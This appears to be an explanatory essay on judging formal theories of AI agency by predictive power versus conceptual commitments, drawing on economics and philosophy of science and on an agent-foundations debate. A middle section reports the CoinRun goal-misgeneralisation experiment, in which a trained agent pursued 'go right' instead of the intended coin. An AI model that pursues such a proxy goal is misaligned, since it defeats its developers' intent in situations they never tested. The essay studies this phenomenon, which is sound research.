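# How to evaluate formal theories of AI agency: predictive power and conceptual commitments

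## What is a theory of agency, and what are the two ways to judge one?

A theory of agency is a formal account of what makes a system an agent, or of how agents choose among their options. Economists and philosophers developed the oldest theories to describe or advise people. Computer scientists later applied several of them to machines, and AI safety researchers now use them to study whether a trained system has goals, what those goals are, and what the system will do in situations its developers never tested. The theories conflict, and their users disagree about how to choose between them. Some judge a theory by whether its predictions are correct. Others look first at what it assumes, because a prediction about "the agent's goal" means little if nobody has settled which part of the system is the agent.

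### Agents, policies and utility functions

In philosophy, an agent is a being with the capacity to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* sets out a standard view on which to act is to do something intentionally, for a reason. Computer scientists usually require less. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) defines an agent as a system that interacts with an environment in cycles. In each cycle, the agent outputs an action and the environment returns an input, which is the agent's perception. Thermostats and chess programs both fit this definition. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) requires goal-directedness in addition to perception and action, as well as a strictly larger system that contains the agent.

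A policy is the rule by which an agent turns its observations into actions. In Hutter's notation, the action $y_k$ in cycle $k$ depends on the whole history of earlier actions and perceptions, $y_1x_1 \ldots y_{k-1}x_{k-1}$. The policy of a program that plays a video game may be a neural network that takes in the pixels on the screen and outputs a button press. Developers often produce such a policy by reinforcement learning, in which they attach a number, the reward, to certain events, and a training algorithm adjusts the network until its actions bring in a lot of reward. After training, they usually freeze the network, so the policy no longer changes.

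A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. A theorist ascribes this function to the finished agent, and it need not match the reward, which is the signal that the developers chose and the training algorithm used.

### Five theories

Expected utility theory is the oldest of the five theories that matter here. An agent assigns a utility to each outcome and a probability to each outcome under each act, then picks the act $A$ with the highest probability-weighted sum of utilities, $EU(A) = \sum_o P_A(o)\,U(o)$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who puts the chance of rain at 0.6 and assigns utility 5 to staying dry while carrying an umbrella, 0 to getting wet, and 10 to staying dry without an umbrella. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has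 an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it.

AIXI is Hutter's idealised learning agent. It starts out ignorant of its environment, considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI is uncomputable, but *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) places this kind of universal AI at the far end of its scale of machine intelligence.

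*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a causal definition of an agent. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to block a pipe works as a plug, but it isn't an agent because it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

Karl Friston and others developed active inference in neuroscience. In this theory, an agent has a model of the observations it expects. When its actual observations differ from the model, it revises the model or acts on the world until the observations fit. The theory represents the agent's preferences as expectations about what it will observe.

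Shard theory, the least formal of the five, is a 2022 proposal by AI alignment researchers about how training shapes values. In this theory, reinforcement builds up many separate influences on behaviour, called "shards", each of which is active in situations like those in which reward strengthened it. A trained system's behaviour then depends on which shards the situation activates, and the system may have no single overall goal.

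### Two standards

One standard is predictive power, which is how well the theory forecasts behaviour that was not used to fit it. The test excludes the fitted behaviour because a theory with enough adjustable parts can reproduce almost any data it was fitted to. For trained systems, the hard cases are out of distribution, in situations unlike those in training.

The other way to judge a theory is by its conceptual commitments, the assumptions it must make before it can predict anything. These should be correct, or at least useful. A critic may reject a theory on these grounds even if all its predictions have come true, for instance because it assumes that a system has one fixed goal when the system has no fixed goal.

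Philosophers had this dispute about people and animals long before it arose for neural networks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Dennett's instrumentalism holds that it is appropriate to ascribe beliefs and desires wherever doing so supports successful predictions. Most defenders of the standard theory of action are realists, who also require the right internal states with the right contents. Decision theory has a similar dispute. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the encyclopedia's entry on the rivals to expected utility, contrasts realists, who think a utility function corresponds to something like strength of desire, with formalists, who think it is a convenient way to represent preferences. The two can agree about every choice an agent will make and still disagree about whether its utilities exist.

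### What a theory has to assume

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that we can determine whether a system has agency only after deciding four things: where its boundary is, what makes it the source of its own actions, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and what counts as adapting. They call such a set of choices a reference frame and regard the choices as arbitrary. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work. The theories above make commitments of this kind, as well as some others.

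A theory of agency must define what counts as an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, collect seven definitions from computer science, which differ widely in what they include. Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook counts anything that can be viewed as sensing its environment and acting on it. A 2024 definition by Masterman and colleagues limits the term "AI agents" to systems that run on language models. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) requires persistent, goal-directed computation in an environment that includes humans, which would exclude a network that plays a video game by itself.

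A theory of agency also involves a choice of boundary between the agent and its environment. Abel and colleagues take an example from the computer scientist Nan Jiang, in which a learning algorithm processes its observations through a neural network. The agent could include all the layers and the random number generator, or only the last few layers, and this choice can change even basic quantities such as the optimal policy. AIXI has a built-in boundary, since the agent and environment are separate except for the symbols they exchange over fixed channels. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) identifies a problem with this assumption. AIXI considers only environments that meet a certain standard of computability, which AIXI itself does not meet, so it never considers a world that contains a second AIXI agent.

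A third commitment concerns what an agent's goals are about. In AIXI, reward is part of the agent's input, so the agent's goal concerns a signal it receives. In expected utility theory, outcomes can include any fact that matters to the decision-maker, even facts she never observes. For example, an agent whose goal is to get a coin and an agent whose goal is to get the reward signal that comes with the coin will behave the same way until someone provides the signal without the coin.

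Expected utility theory also requires each agent to have a single utility function, and a ranking of outcomes is not enough to determine it. Suppose the walker's utilities are 4, 2 and 8 instead of 5, 0 and 10. The outcomes are still in the same order, but leaving the umbrella at home now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4. Some theorists doubt that people have even a single ranking. Amartya Sen proposed in 1977 that describing a person's psychology requires three: one for narrow self-interest, one for self-interest widened by sympathy, and one for commitments that may conflict with both. Shard theory drops the assumption that a trained network has a single utility function.

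Finally, a theory may describe actual agents or idealise them. Expected utility theory has been used for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that although the theory often predicts people's choices poorly, this does not settle whether people ought to choose as it says.

Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose among such commitments, but they suggest that Dennett's position could become a rule for choosing the frame that predicts or explains best. If the rule worked, the second standard would largely reduce to the first. But the rule needs observations on which the candidate frames disagree, and those may not be available when somebody has to choose.

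### The CoinRun experiment

CoinRun is a simple platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play CoinRun from the pixels on the screen. In their training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Reaching it ended the episode and earned a reward of 10, the only reward available. The network was modest even then, and the case is useful now mainly because it is simple enough to check.

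The trained agent reliably reached the coin. "It seeks the coin" explains this, and so does "it goes right". Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, write the ambiguity down exactly. Let $R$ be the reward for getting the coin, $R'$ a reward for reaching the right-hand end, $\mathcal{E}$ the set of training levels, and $\pi^R$ a policy that maximises the expected value of $R$. The trained policy $\pi$ then satisfies

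$$\pi|_{\mathcal{E}} \approx \pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}}.$$

More levels of the same kind cannot distinguish between the two accounts. Armstrong and colleagues trained their own agent on 100,000 levels and found the same ambiguity.

Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as well as before. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in new levels but doesn't pursue the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper, repeated the experiment with the same result.

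It is hard to tell whether the agent "ignored" the coin, because an agent that runs right will often hit it by accident. In the replication by Armstrong and colleagues, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a simple script that only moved and jumped rightwards got it in 55.50%. They attribute the difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards, which seems plausible. Their company was presenting its own remedy, but these figures are for the ordinary agent. Langosco and colleagues instead compared their agent with a policy that could not see the coin. Their agent missed the coin less often than that policy did, so it may have kept a weak tendency to seek the coin.

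A third account is that the agent heads for the wall at the end of the level. Later retellings tend not to distinguish this from the second account. For example, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the learned goal as "go to the end of the level". Langosco and colleagues distinguished the two accounts by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time.

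| Account | Coin at the far right | Coin elsewhere | Permeable end wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| It seeks the coin | Runs right | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| It seeks the end wall | Runs right | Runs right | Stays at the wall or returns to it |
| It goes right | Runs right | Runs right | Passes through |
| Observed | Ran right | Generally ran right | Passed through, 114 times out of 114 |

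The two accounts make the same prediction in the first column, but their commitments already differ. Saying that the agent seeks the coin commits us to a goal about an object, which the network must pick out from the pixels wherever it appears. "It goes right" requires only a direction, and we could restate it as a habit of movement without mentioning goals. Before anyone moved the coin, the agent's behaviour gave no reason to prefer either account, so the choice had to rest on arguments about how such networks learn. Langosco and colleagues, for example, expect training to favour a stand-in for the intended goal when the stand-in is easier to learn.

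The experiment also raises the boundary question. The training method uses an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. The developers had rewarded reaching the coin, but the actor went right and the critic's estimates were highest near the end wall. Across 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those estimates. A theorist who wants to give this system one utility function must first decide whether the critic is part of the agent.

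Under the causal definition, the frozen network is generally not an agent, because it would go on pressing the same buttons if someone changed what its actions do. Kenton and colleagues locate the agent in the training process, which would have produced a different policy in a different environment. The CoinRun results support this point about training, since goal generalisation improved greatly once Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. Someone who accepts the causal definition can predict the run to the right as accurately as anyone else and still deny that the network had a goal.

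## Do false assumptions matter if the predictions succeed?

Economists were already debating this question in the 1930s and 1940s. The standard theory of the firm assumes that businesses maximise their expected returns, and critics objected that real businessmen don't do anything so elaborate. A businessman might say, for instance, that he sets his prices based on average cost. Milton Friedman replied in a 1953 essay that such objections are largely irrelevant, because the test of a theory is whether its predictions are accurate enough for the purpose at hand. He did not consider the realism of its assumptions a separate test.

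### Friedman's leaves

Friedman argued that a useful theory explains a lot with a little, so it has to leave out almost everything, which makes its description of the world false. A completely realistic theory of the wheat market would have to include the colour of each trader's eyes. Nobody wants such a theory, so a critic must say which omissions are acceptable, and Friedman thought that we can find out only by comparing predictions. The formula for a body falling in a vacuum, $s = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$, gives almost the right time for a compact ball dropped from a roof and a very wrong one for a feather, although the air pressure is about 15 pounds per square inch in both cases. Whether 15 is close enough to zero depends on the object, and we learn this by experiment.

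He then supposed that the leaves on a tree are positioned as if each leaf deliberately sought as much sunlight as possible, knew the relevant physics, and could move at once to any free spot. This hypothesis correctly predicts that leaves are generally denser on the south side of a tree, and less so where something shades that side. Leaves know no physics and cannot move from place to place, but Friedman did not count this against the hypothesis, which is only about where the leaves are. He treated firms the same way, and argued that we should expect them to behave as if they were maximising returns because those that fall far short tend to lose money and close, whatever their managers are thinking.

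Someone who applies expected utility theory to a trained network can make almost the same argument. A network trained on reward may act as if it were maximising something, regardless of how it computes its actions.

Friedman's view was less extreme than his slogan, "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions". He preferred the ordinary explanation that leaves grow where there is more sun, because it belongs to a general theory that has survived many other tests. In *Controversies on the Empirical Significance of Auxiliary Assumptions*, Caamaño Alegre (2020) reads him as a realist of sorts who valued false assumptions because they help uncover truths behind appearances.

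Friedman also regarded the conditions under which a theory works as part of the theory. He thought economists could predict the effect of a cigarette tax on retail prices quite well by treating the manufacturers as perfect competitors. The same assumption would have failed under wartime price controls. Perfect competitors facing higher costs and a fixed price would have made fewer cigarettes, but the real firms made many more, apparently because each wanted to keep its market share. Friedman thought economists would have foreseen this failure. It is hard to see how they could have done so without asking whether perfect competition was still close enough to the truth in wartime, which is the kind of question he wanted to set aside.

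The leaves raise the same difficulty. The "as if" hypothesis and the growth explanation predict equally well until someone builds a high wall on the south side of a full-grown tree. The "as if" hypothesis then implies that the leaves rearrange themselves at once, while the growth explanation implies that the tree changes slowly, as new leaves come in.

Tony Lawson, an economist whom Caamaño Alegre quotes, gives a more absurd example: if all polar bears eat snow and all snow-eaters are white, then all polar bears are white. The conclusion may well be true, but the premises don't explain why polar bears are white. Friedman could answer that the same premises make a false prediction about any brown dog that eats snow, so they fail his test too. I think this answer is right, but it depends on someone having observed snow-eaters other than polar bears.

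### Three kinds of assumption

In *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory* (1981), the philosopher Alan Musgrave argues that Friedman reached his position by failing to distinguish three kinds of assumption. A negligibility assumption states that some factor has too little effect to matter. A domain assumption limits the cases to which the theory applies. A heuristic assumption simplifies the first steps of a theory and should be dropped in later ones.

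One sentence can express any of the three. Caamaño Alegre repeats Musgrave's example of an economist who writes "assume that the budget is balanced". She may mean that a deficit would make no detectable difference, a claim that can be true of a government with a large deficit and that other economists can test. She may mean that her results hold only for balanced budgets, in which case the rarer such budgets are, the less her theory covers. Or she may mean to bring in deficits later, in which case we should judge her by whether she manages it. Newton, for example, at first neglected the pull of the planets on one another. When astronomers' observations became more precise, he treated his earlier account as a first approximation and began to work out the corrections.

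Musgrave's distinction also helps with theories of agency, although the same assumption can belong to different kinds in different uses.

AIXI's unlimited computation is a heuristic assumption. Hutter takes a step towards relaxing it by describing a version with caps on running time and program length. But the computation this version needs grows exponentially with the permitted program length, so it is still far from practical. For a program that plays noughts and crosses, unlimited computation is a negligibility assumption, because an ordinary computer can search every possible game.

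The assumption that there is a sharp boundary between agent and environment is best read as a domain assumption. It is nearly true of a network that can only press buttons in a video game, but false of a program that can edit the files containing its own instructions. A theory that depends on the boundary does not cover that program until somebody extends it.

The assumption that a network's preferences are fixed may be a negligibility assumption when the network is frozen and the task is short. If developers retrain the network several times over a year, its preferences may change too much to neglect, and the assumption then limits the theory to the periods between training runs.

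Musgrave suspected that theorists shift from one kind of assumption to another under criticism without noticing. A defender of fixed preferences might begin by claiming that retraining hardly changes what a model prefers. When an experiment shows a large change, she replies that the theory was only meant to cover models between training runs. When preferences turn out to change within a single conversation too, she says that the assumption was a first approximation. Each reply may be reasonable, but the theory now predicts much less than it did at the start, even though the assumption is still worded the same way.

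Researchers also make some false assumptions because they cannot solve the problem without them. Hindriks (2005), in *Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions*, calls these tractability assumptions. His main example is Robert Solow's method for measuring productivity growth, which nobody can observe directly. Solow assumed perfect competition so that he could calculate it from prices and quantities. Productivity measured this way rose in booms and fell in recessions. Robert Hall later dropped the assumption and argued that it had produced at least part of this pattern, because firms were charging more than their marginal cost. An AI system's goals are also unobservable, so a researcher who infers them from behaviour runs a similar risk. If she makes a false assumption about how well the system plans, she could wrongly conclude that it has a strange preference.

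Uskali Mäki, another philosopher of economics, defends some false assumptions even when they yield no successful predictions. According to Caamaño Alegre, he values them for isolating a single cause. Von Thünen's model of farming around an isolated city leaves out rivers, hills and differences in soil to show how distance from the city affects land use. One could defend AIXI in the same way, as a study of ideal learning and planning without any practical limits. Mäki also warns that a theory can leave out too much, like a biology of the human body without the heart. For trained networks, computational limits may be too important to leave out, because they affect which goals are easy to learn.

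### The Lucas critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that a model can forecast well for years and still be useless for choosing a policy. One of his examples was the Phillips curve, the observed tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Many economists had concluded from this that a government could lower unemployment by accepting permanent inflation.

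Lucas asks what sellers would have to be doing to produce such a pattern. Each seller sees the price of her own goods but not the general price level. When her price rises unexpectedly, either demand for her goods has gone up, in which case she should produce more, or all prices have gone up, in which case she should not. She cannot tell which, so she assumes a bit of both and produces somewhat more. Averaged over all markets, output is

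$$y_t = \theta\beta\,(p_t - \bar{p}_t) + y_{pt},$$

where $y_t$ is output, $y_{pt}$ is normal output, $p_t$ is the general price level and $\bar{p}_t$ is the level that sellers expected, all in logarithms. The number $\beta$ measures how strongly sellers respond when they think their own goods have become relatively dearer, and $\theta$ is the share of a surprise that they put down to their own market.

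Now suppose that prices have been rising by $\pi$ a year on average and that sellers know this. They expect $\bar{p}_t = p_{t-1} + \pi$, which gives

$$y_t = \theta\beta\,(p_t - p_{t-1}) - \theta\beta\pi + y_{pt}.$$

The first bracket is the inflation rate. As long as $\pi$ stays the same, the term $-\theta\beta\pi$ is a constant, and an economist who plots output against inflation will find a stable upward line. With $\theta\beta = 0.5$ and $\pi = 2\%$, output is about 1% above normal in years with 4% inflation. A government that relied on this line might aim for 6% inflation every year and expect output to stay 2% above normal. But once sellers expect 6%, $\pi$ rises to 6%, the two terms cancel, and output returns to normal. If the new policy also makes the general price level harder to predict, sellers will attribute more of each surprise to general inflation, so $\theta$ falls and the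 line becomes flatter.

The old line had fitted the data well. Lucas praises the forecasters of his day and attributes part of their success to re-estimating their equations and adjusting them after recent errors. These corrections keep forecasts for the next few quarters close to the actual values, but they do not show what a new policy would do.

The errors can also be large. Economists had estimated the effect of an investment tax credit by assuming that firms expected it to last. A temporary credit gives firms a reason to invest before it ends. In Lucas's rough calculation, a credit that is usually off for five years and then on for one has about 4.5 times the effect of a permanent credit, although he thought a better treatment of delays would lower this figure.

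Lucas's remedy was to estimate how people's decision rules depend on the policy they face. This requires a theory of what people want and know. His own theory assumes idealised people who form the best possible expectations, which is thoroughly unrealistic by Friedman's standards. Lucas even says that almost everything in his essay was already implicit in earlier work, including Friedman's book on consumption. He objected to one particular false assumption, that people's decision rules would stay the same when the policy changed.

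### A rule that fails after retraining

The critique also applies to trained systems. Suppose developers train a model to answer questions, giving it 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". An evaluator finds that the model answers every question, even kinds it gets right only 30% of the time. Her rule, "it always answers", predicts the model's behaviour perfectly on new questions.

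The developers then retrain the model with a penalty of $c$ points for each wrong answer. If the chance of being right is $p$, answering has an expected score of $p - c(1-p)$, which is above zero only when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With a penalty of 1 point, the best policy is to answer only when the chance of being right is above 50%. With a penalty of 3 points, the threshold rises to 75%. The evaluator's rule does not include the penalty, so it still predicts an answer to every question. A theory that training pushes the model towards a higher expected score covers both the old and new models with one formula.

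Unlike Lucas's sellers, who adjust their own behaviour once they understand a new policy, a frozen network would go on answering everything if the developers changed only the scoring. The evaluator's rule would still hold in that case, but it could fail if the developers retrained the network.

The theory of what produced the behaviour can also fail, because it assumes that training gets close to the best policy and that the network can estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. The retrained model might instead learn to output "I don't know" whenever a question looks obscure, much as the CoinRun agent learned to move right.

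### Which assumption is at fault?

Suppose that, after retraining with a penalty of 1 point, the model still answers the questions that it gets right only 30% of the time. It loses an average of 0.4 points on each, whereas the theory predicted that it would decline to answer them. Training may not have pushed it towards a higher score. Or it may have, but the model overestimates its accuracy on these questions as 60%, or the developers stopped training too soon. The result does not show which explanation is correct.

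Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, described this problem in physics. Caamaño Alegre illustrates his point with a physicist who uses a mercury thermometer to test a hypothesis about heat. The test also relies on assumptions about how mercury expands, so a failed prediction counts against the hypothesis and those assumptions together. Duhem's own example was Newton's theory that light consists of particles, which implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Experiments showed the opposite, which proved that something in the theory was wrong, but the mistake could have been either the claim that light consists of particles or Newton's account of how water acts on them. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine went further and claimed that a theorist can always save a hypothesis by changing other assumptions.

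Karl Popper thought that scientists can often do better than this. They can keep the surrounding assumptions, replace the main hypothesis, and see whether the new combination fits the result. If it does, the surrounding assumptions were probably not to blame. They can also test an assumption separately. In the invented case, the evaluator could ask the model how confident it is in each answer and compare its stated confidence with how often it is right. She would still have to assume that the stated confidence matches whatever guides the model's decision to answer.

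Around 1970, Imre Lakatos proposed judging a series of theories instead of a single one. A research programme has a core that its supporters refuse to give up and other assumptions that they are willing to change. A change counts in the programme's favour if it leads to predictions of new facts and some of them are confirmed. If each change only accommodates the latest failure, the programme is degenerating. For example, eighteenth-century chemists believed that metals give off a substance called phlogiston when heated in air, but the metals gain weight. Some defenders suggested that phlogiston has negative weight, but they had no independent evidence for this.

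The claim that the model is overconfident can pass or fail this test. If the model's confidence in its answers is 60%, it should answer when the penalty is 1 point, where the threshold is 50%, and decline when the penalty is 3 points, where the threshold is 75%. The developers can check this by retraining it with the higher penalty, provided that the retraining doesn't change its confidence. If the model still answers and defenders of the claim reply that it must be even more confident than they thought, they are only adjusting the theory to fit the result.

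Lakatos's test can take a long time to give a result. Copernicus's theory implied that the stars should appear to shift as the Earth moves round the Sun, but nobody could see this shift. His supporters said the stars were too far away for anyone to see it. This looked like an excuse until astronomers measured the shift in the 1830s, almost 300 years after Copernicus published his theory. Developers who have to decide whether to release a model cannot wait that long.

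The choice between the two standards matters least while conditions stay the same. An evaluator who only wants to predict a frozen model's answers to familiar kinds of question can use whatever rule has worked so far, because any false assumption that affects those answers should already have caused errors. Before a retraining run, she has no errors from the new model to learn from, so she has to decide which of her assumptions the training is likely to make false.

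## Should theories of agency be tested by experiment?

An experiment can refute a theory of agency only if the theory makes a claim about actual systems. Many theories in agent foundations, the search for a mathematical account of what agents are and how they reason, make no such claim. They are normative, meaning that they describe how an ideal agent would reason and choose. Descriptive theories are about the agents that evolution and training produce.

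### Ideal agents and actual ones

Much normative work starts from AIXI and tries to remove its unrealistic features, such as unlimited computing power and a position outside its environment. Embedded agency is the study of how an agent should reason when it is part of the world it is reasoning about. Such an agent has to model a world larger than itself and ensure that any successor it builds keeps its goals. Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them, which an agent with limited computing time often needs to do. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how to choose when none of the agent's hypotheses describes the world completely. Roughly, the agent considers a set of probability distributions and prepares for the worst of them.

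Descriptive work includes John Wentworth's mathematical models of agents, shard theory, and the causal definition of an agent. Its most ambitious aim is to infer a system's goals and how it represents the world from a low-level description, such as the weights of a neural network or a cell-by-cell model of a squirrel. Shard theorists have the more modest aim of understanding how goals form well enough to guide the process during training.

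These jobs need different knowledge. A programmer who wants to write a perfect chess program must know the rules of chess, but someone who wants to summarise how an existing program plays could begin by recording its moves. Some researchers once hoped that normative work would let them build a safe AI by hand, from principles they understood. That hope has faded because developers have made rapid progress with trained networks, which nobody designs this way.

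Suppose a language model gives a probability of 60% to a mathematical statement and 60% to its negation. The laws of probability require the two to add up to 100%. This is evidence against the descriptive theory that the model's answers express coherent probabilities, because that theory is about this model. It doesn't show that the laws are wrong, just as a pupil's mistake in a sum doesn't show that arithmetic is wrong.

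Critics can still attack a normative theory by argument. They can show that its requirements conflict, or that an agent who followed it would do badly in a case it was meant to cover. One such objection, found without an experiment, is that AIXI cannot consider a world that contains a second AIXI.

### How an ideal becomes a prediction

A normative theory predicts something about trained systems only if we add a claim that connects them with the ideal, usually that training pushes them towards it. In the example, the model's total of 120% should then move towards 100% as training continues. A fall to 108% and then to 103% would support this claim. If the total stayed at 120%, the claim would be false for this property of this model, but the laws of probability would be unaffected. The experiment therefore tests the claim about training, which matters a great deal for safety because developers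 release trained systems, not ideal ones.

One popular argument is that we should expect advanced AI systems to maximise expected utility, because an agent that does not can be exploited through a series of trades that it will accept and that will certainly leave it worse off. *There are no coherence theorems* denies that the theorems usually cited in support of this argument exist. Even if they did, training would tend to remove this weakness only if something in training exploited it.

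A selection process can also favour something other than the ideal. Imagine gamblers who can repeatedly bet any share of their money, at even odds, on a coin that lands their way 60% of the time. Each pound staked returns £1.20 on average, so a gambler who wants to maximise her expected wealth should stake everything in every round. The Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets, instead picks the share $f$ that maximises the long-run growth rate of her money,

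$$g(f) = 0.6\ln(1+f) + 0.4\ln(1-f),$$

which gives $f = 0.2$. After 20 rounds, a typical gambler who stakes a fifth of her money each time has about 1.5 times what she started with. A gambler who stakes everything has about a 1 in 27,000 chance of having any money at all. Someone who studied only the gamblers still at the table would find hardly any who maximise expected wealth, even if many had started out that way.

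Training may be biased toward robust settings of a network's weights. Many settings can score equally well on the training tasks, but only some keep working when every weight changes a little. Training is more likely to find these because they take up more of the space of possible weights. Some researchers expect this to explain why trained and evolved systems divide into modules. A theory of ideal performance ranks equally good settings the same, so it cannot predict which of them training will find.

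### Altair's case

In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) argues that his research on agents is neither science nor mathematics in the usual sense. Scientists look for a theory that explains what they have observed, then check its predictions. Mathematicians derive theorems from axioms that need not describe anything real. Altair wants to understand something real, but his methods are almost entirely mathematical. When people ask which experiments he plans to do, the question seems as misplaced to him as asking why he hasn't built a physical prototype.

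Altair gives several reasons for not relying on experiments in his own research. The powerful agents he is worried about do not exist yet, and he thinks that building one to test would be fatal by default. Existing models, in his view, do not show the phenomenon he studies. He also doesn't think he lacks information. A chemist needs experiments because everyday observation is compatible with many theories of matter. In AI, he argues, we already know the underlying laws: the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms that developers run. We don't know what follows from these laws, for instance how many AI systems would show instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as money or computing power. Altair accepts that other areas of AI safety need experiments on current models, because they ask different questions.

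His claim that the powerful agents do not exist yet is a weak reason to say his work isn't science. Another commenter on the post pointed out that physicists are doing science when they work out what will happen to the universe in 2 trillion years.

The claim about known laws is more interesting, but knowing the laws is often not enough. Physicists have known the equations of fluid flow since the nineteenth century, and meteorologists still need measurements and simulations to forecast the weather. Mateusz Bagiński, who came to think that Altair might be right about agents, warned in a comment that agents might instead resemble such complex systems. His example was Kleiber's law, under which an animal's energy use rises roughly as the three-quarter power of its mass, so an animal 10,000 times heavier uses only about 1,000 times as much energy. Geoffrey West and colleagues derived the law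 from the properties of the networks that carry resources around the body, but they knew what to derive because biologists had already measured it.

### The computability analogy

Altair's main precedent is computability theory, the study of what computers can and cannot do in principle. Alan Turing published his founding paper in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic general-purpose computer, and Altair doubts that experiments played any part in it.

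Reasoning alone can settle some questions in this field, as a famous proof shows. Suppose someone has written a program $H$ that takes any program and any input and correctly reports whether the program would eventually stop. We could then write a program $D$ that takes a program $p$ and uses $H$ to check whether $p$ would stop when given its own text. If $p$ would stop, $D$ runs forever, and otherwise $D$ stops. When given its own text, $D$ stops if and only if it doesn't stop, which is impossible, so nobody can write $H$. The proof doesn't depend on what the computer is made of.

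Altair hopes to prove theorems about agents that are equally independent of what the agents are made of. He thinks that people in Charles Babbage's time could have worked out the theory of computation if they had urgently needed it, but that Archimedes could not have, because nothing in his life would have suggested the right concepts. He also thinks that researchers today have as much experience of agents as Turing had of computers.

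Altair's account of Turing's motives is doubtful. He wrote that Turing wanted to understand computation so that people could build better computers. Two commenters, gjm and dsj, replied that the theory came before Turing's practical work, and dsj recalled from a biography that Turing had designed it to solve a problem in pure mathematics posed by David Hilbert. Altair answered that he was not very confident of his version. The correction doesn't affect his claim about experiments, but it makes Turing a less reassuring example, because Turing's theory became useful for a purpose he had not been pursuing, and safety researchers cannot count on the same luck.

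Another, more important difference is that definitions of agency, such as the seven that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collected, have not converged as definitions of computation did. Alonzo Church had proposed a definition of computation that looked nothing like Turing's, and Turing showed that the two cover exactly the same functions. This agreement gave mathematicians a good reason to trust them without experiment. For agency, Altair himself writes that he and his colleagues are still working out which mathematical objects to study. The proof about $H$ succeeds because "program" and "stop" have exact meanings. A proof about agents could be just as rigorous, but we would need a further reason to believe it applies to the systems developers build.

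A correct theorem may still be of little use in practice. Suppose one method for solving a problem with $n$ parts takes $10^{30} \times n$ steps and another takes $2^n$. In complexity theory, which studies how much time computations need, the first method counts as efficient and the second does not. For 50 parts, a computer that does a billion steps a second would finish the second method in about 13 days and the first in over a quadrillion years. We have to look at the problems people need to solve to know whether the classification or the running time for 50 parts matters.

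### Forgotten theories and failed experiments

That last objection comes from the longest reply to Altair's post, by an anonymous commenter who does not work in AI safety. The commenter mainly objects that computability is a success chosen after the fact. People remember the mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the far larger amount that never did. Computation has a compact theory, but many other intuitive ideas have none, and agency may be one of them. For every simplified model that predicts well, many equally elegant ones fail, and the commenter thinks that only observation can tell them apart.

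A commenter called aysja answered with a list of ideas that came largely from thought, including Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, several of Galileo's concepts of motion, and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that the hereditary material would be an aperiodic crystal, an ordered structure that does not simply repeat. Aysja added that most experiments also lead nowhere, and nobody takes this as a reason to give up on them. Thought, like experiment, can be worth using even if it usually fails, as long as its successes are valuable enough.

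The anonymous commenter replied that experiments are supposed to eliminate ideas, and that scientists accepted theories like Einstein's only after checking them against observations. As aysja argued, counting failures doesn't settle the question. But the commenter has a point, because an experimenter whose hypothesis is false has a good chance of finding out, while a theorist can spend years proving correct theorems about definitions that fit no real system.

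Altair said the commenter had read him too strictly. He had not meant "experiments" to include all contact with reality, and he constantly worried about whether his assumptions matched it. Once he had a theory that made strong claims, he would look for ways to apply it. He had been working for a little over three years, did not have such a theory yet, and thought he might need a few more years.

This reduces much of the disagreement to one about timing. The remaining question is whether observation should help theorists choose their concepts at the start. The anonymous commenter points out that humans and current AI models resemble the agents of theory in some ways but not others, and wants a theory of agency to explain which ways. If a theory applies to neither, it is unclear why it would apply to the first powerful AI systems, which may be just as messy.

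A theorist could answer that her theory becomes accurate only for very capable agents, much as the ideal gas law becomes more accurate at low pressure. This is a reasonable answer, and she can test it now. If it is true, the theory should fit today's stronger models better than weaker ones. If the fit does not improve with capability, she loses her reason for trusting the theory about future systems.

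Another commenter, Nate Showell, compared the field to string theory and complained that it makes no testable predictions about current or near-future systems. Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of learning agents, offered a counterexample. AIXI predicts its observations with a universal distribution, which weights each program that could have produced them by $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. Wyeth had predicted that language models would be reasonably good at predicting sequences drawn from this distribution from the start of each sequence, without extra training. He reported that they apparently are, and wanted to see a follow-up experiment.

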